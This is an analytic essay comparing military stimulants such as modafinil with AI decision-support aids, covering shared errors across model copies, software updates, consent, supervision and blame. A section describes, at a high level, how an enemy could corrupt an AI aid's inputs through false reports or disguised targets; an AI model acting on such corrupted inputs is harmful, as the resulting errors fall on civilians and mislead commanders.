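The comparison breaks down mainly over how the two aids work. A stimulant acts directly on the user's brain, whereas an AI aid gives advice that someone can check. The AI aid also changes with each version, while the drug is the same in every tablet. It can repeat one mistake across a whole force, and an enemy could tamper with it in a way that isn't possible with a drug. The comparison is more useful for understanding the pressures that armed forces put on users and who should be held responsible when something goes wrong.

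### Writers who group drugs with AI

Most writers who group drugs and AI together as military enhancements have in mind AI that connects to the brain. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (2022), by Moreno, Gross and colleagues, takes as its main example the brain-computer interface, which reads brain signals through electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull and turns them into commands for a device. *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, by Kamienski, a historian of drugs in war, describes a version in which AI detects overload or anxiety and then stimulates the brain to correct it. His *All Too Quiet on the Western Neuroenhancement Front* (2026) argues that a military that accepts go pills need not regard brain stimulation from outside the skull as more controversial.

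A program that ranks targets on a screen differs from an implant, so each of these writers' points needs its own argument before it applies there. Moreno and colleagues' warnings about hacking, biased algorithms and opaque decisions carry over easily, because those problems come from the AI, not the electrodes. Their medical worries, including estimates they cite of a 20 to 40 percent risk of surgical complications from implants, do not apply to an officer reading a target list.

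Kamienski's worry about autonomy partly applies to AI aids. He writes that people can usually feel caffeine or a stimulant working, whereas a brain interface works below awareness. An ordinary AI aid is easier to notice than either, because the officer can see its advice. But Kamienski also fears that interfaces will "filter, prioritize, and narrow options", and software that ranks courses of action does this too, without showing the officer which options it left out.

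His evidence that people defer to AI comes from the Pennsylvania chatbot experiments described earlier. Those experiments involved no brain interface, so they are more relevant to decision software than to his own subject.

Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025), in *Augmentation Nation*, come closer to a direct comparison, listing modafinil, brain-computer interfaces and AI decision-support systems together as "cognitive augmentation". Their list groups technologies by what they improve, whereas philosophers tend to care more about how they improve it. Lin and colleagues count a drug or an implant as an enhancement but a smartphone as a mere tool, because the phone stays outside the body. They allow that a tool its user is rarely without may be "internal" enough to count as an enhancement. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give the example of a calculator, which produces the right answer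 without making its user any better at arithmetic.

### Changing a person or supplying an answer

A small experiment suggests that chatbots, like calculators, help people perform a task without changing their underlying ability. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week study in which 30 adults did eight exercises, including logic problems and reading comprehension. Half the adults could use ChatGPT, and they did several of the exercises faster or more accurately than the others. Everyone also took parts of a standard intelligence test before and after the four weeks, and the two groups' scores changed by similar amounts. With 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest gain or loss in ability.

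An AI aid supplies an answer that other people can inspect. If software mistakes a school for a barracks, another analyst can look at the photograph. This remedy for overconfidence is mostly missing when modafinil is the cause, because nothing in the plan shows that the planner was overconfident, and a colleague can only watch how the planner behaves.

The remedy works only if someone uses it. A satellite image showing the school's playground had existed for about eight years before the Minab strike.

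The two aids also differ in how long their effects last. A pilot who has taken a tablet must wait for it to wear off, while an officer can close a program at once. But a false entry that the software has put into a report or database can go on misleading people long after a drug would have worn off.

### Software that changes

Drug developers begin with a phase 1 trial, which tests whether a compound is toxic. Nobody can tell the first volunteers much about the risks, because the trial exists to find them. Moreno and colleagues see a similar problem in research on brain interfaces whose AI adapts to the user, since new risks may build up as the person and the software react to each other. A drug's composition stays the same once it leaves this stage, but software that keeps changing brings back some of that uncertainty with every version.

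Not all military software changes this much. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones relied on elaborate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Even with a modern system that learns from data, a headquarters can refuse updates and keep a version it has tested. The program then stays the same, but its accuracy still depends on conditions. Similarly, the same tablet does less for someone on a second night without sleep. The contrast between fixed drugs and changing software is therefore a matter of degree, and it strengthens the case for monitoring after approval.

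### Errors that everyone shares

The Belgian student pilots differed widely in how much modafinil helped them, and one pilot's poor response doesn't affect how another responds. But copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistake when they are given the same kind of case.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 analysts each review one file of a similar type, and that each has a 1 percent chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, about ten files will be wrong, and the total will nearly always fall between 2 and 20. If instead all 1,000 accept the output of one model, which has a 1 percent chance of misreading all files of that type and otherwise reads them all correctly, the expected number of errors is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance of no errors and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. A force could use such a model for years and take its clean record as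 proof of safety.

Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If three analysts each have an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If three headquarters instead ask copies of one model that is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the copies all make the same errors, the majority will still be wrong 10 percent of the time, and asking more copies won't lower that rate.

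Experience with the drugs suggests trying an aid on each user separately, but this lesson applies less to an AI model because its users share the same faults. A thousand officers could each try a model for an afternoon without encountering a rare fault, whereas one thorough test could find it and one correction could fix it for everyone. Individual trials would still show which officers accept bad advice too readily. Shared errors also give a force a reason to keep some analysts working without the model, so that their mistakes differ from the model's.

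### An enemy who can reach the aid

An enemy cannot alter the tablet in a pilot's pocket but can corrupt the information an AI aid uses, by planting false reports, disguising vehicles or breaking into networks. Past performance is therefore a poorer guide for an AI aid than for a drug. Suppose an aid is right in 95 percent of ordinary cases, and an enemy disguises one case in ten so well that the aid gets only 20 percent of those right. Overall accuracy falls only to 87.5 percent, but the added errors fall in the cases that matter most, because those are the ones the enemy will have chosen to disguise.

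An enemy can also cut a commander's connection to an AI aid, whereas a go pill needs no network. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects that the Pentagon's reliance on closed frontier models, the most advanced commercial systems, centralises command, although subordinates are supposed to carry out a commander's intent when they are cut off. Davis and colleagues warn that troops who depend on a drug or a device may be fit for a mission only while they have it. A squadron that runs out of pills still has all its pilots and can let them sleep, but a headquarters that has cut analysts because it had the software cannot quickly get them back.

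### Ethics without a patient

Pilots had a special claim to refuse go pills because the drug entered their bodies. Erler and Müller think that forcing people to use an invasive brain interface could infringe their right to bodily integrity. They find it less obvious that an employer wrongs workers by requiring a headset that monitors attention, since employers already impose training. An AI aid on a screen intrudes even less. A commander can order staff to use a particular map, and the same authority seems to cover software.

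Informed consent therefore does not apply to AI aids, but an officer has another ground for refusal. An officer who doubts a target list is protecting the people near the target, whom nobody will ask for consent. Unlike a pilot who accepts a risk to his own health, the officer cannot accept the risk on those civilians' behalf. The objection is thus closer to a duty than to a personal right, and a commander needs a better reason than convenience to override it.

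Medical ethics also brings in people whose job is to object. Moreno and colleagues describe American rules for military experiments that keep superior officers away when researchers recruit volunteers and provide for an independent monitor. Software comes with no such person, so a force that buys it would have to create the post.

Ethicists ask whether go pills are necessary, and the same test applies almost unchanged to software. A commander offered a targeting aid can ask whether more analysts, or a slower campaign, would serve as well. Moreno and colleagues criticise a 2020 RAND study for asking specialists which brain-interface capabilities would be useful in ground operations without asking whether existing technology could do the same. Military drug research could be just as vague. A 2019 consent form for an Army study of anti-fatigue drugs told volunteers only that they would contribute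 to medical knowledge and to the study of "possible uses" in a military setting.

### Beyond human ability

Stimulants mainly restore a tired person's performance, although *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare* (Evans, Gross and Shandler, 2025) gives modafinil as an example of enhancement. An AI aid that combines more data than a staff could read, or drafts a course of action in under a minute, does something that even a rested person can't. The modest benefits of stimulants are therefore no reason to expect only modest benefits from AI.

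An AI aid becomes harder to supervise as it becomes more capable. Researchers can compare a tired pilot's flying with the same pilot's rested flying, but users have no such standard for an aid that outperforms them. Their corrections may also do harm. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time and an officer 80 percent, an officer who overrules it at every disagreement will be right only 80 percent of the time. Human review improves on the aid only when the reviewer has information it lacks, such as a newer photograph, or can tell which of its answers are doubtful.

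Novices may benefit more than experts from drugs, brain stimulation and AI aids alike. Kamienski reports that brain stimulation tends to help novices and do little for experts, and that it made beginner jazz musicians more creative but hindered experienced ones. The knapsack experiment with stimulants found a similar reversal, and the best Air Force planning tool beat people who were working outside their expertise. People who start low have more room to improve, which may explain part of the pattern. Even so, a trial on novices is weak evidence that any of these aids will help an experienced staff.

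### Autopilots and staff officers

An autopilot is a better model than a drug for errors that people miss because they have stopped watching, and for fading skills, which Erler and Müller treat as part of a general "autopilot problem". Many crews share the same autopilot software, so it is also a better model for faults that affect many users at once. But an autopilot has a set altitude to hold, and the instruments soon show whether it is holding it, while a commander has no such gauge for a plan. An autopilot also doesn't have to persuade anyone, unlike an AI aid that advises a commander.

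An AI aid that gives advice is more like a human staff officer than a drug. From the Green Notebook's *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025), a guide for army officers, recommends treating the AI as a junior staff officer or trusted co-worker and improving its drafts through conversation. Commanders already know how to question a subordinate's sources and ask for another option. Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) argues for judging AI partly by how well it fits the team of people and machines around it, and commanders judge a new team member in the same way.

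An AI aid stops resembling a staff officer when something goes wrong. A commander can ask a captain what he knew, remove him or teach him to do better, and one captain's bad habits seldom spread through the whole army. A captain also does not hand over 300 plans at once. A scholar and Army reserve officer writing in Asia Times wants AI agents to take over routine staff work so that headquarters can shrink. If that happens, the software will replace some of the junior officers who might have caught its mistakes and who would have learned to command by doing that work.

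Neither model explains the pressure to use an aid, or users' faith in its benefits, as well as the drugs do.

| Subject | Lesson from the drugs | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The benefit is mostly a return towards rested performance | Not at all | AI aids can do things no rested person can |
| Efficacy | Users' praise does not show that decisions improved | Fully | Users of either aid cannot see how the same mission would have gone without it |
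| Confidence | An aid can raise confidence more than accuracy | Partly | It happened with a chatbot too, but people can check advice against evidence |
| Refusal | Permission to decline means little if the schedule assumes the aid | Partly | The pressure is the same, but the ground for refusing is harm to others, not to one's own body |
| Supervision | Approve each use, try the aid first and keep records | Partly | Updates, shared errors and enemy interference call for repeated tests of the software itself |
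| Blame | Examine whoever approved the aid and the schedule, as well as the user | Fully | Those choices shape the user's decision in both cases, and software adds developers and data owners |
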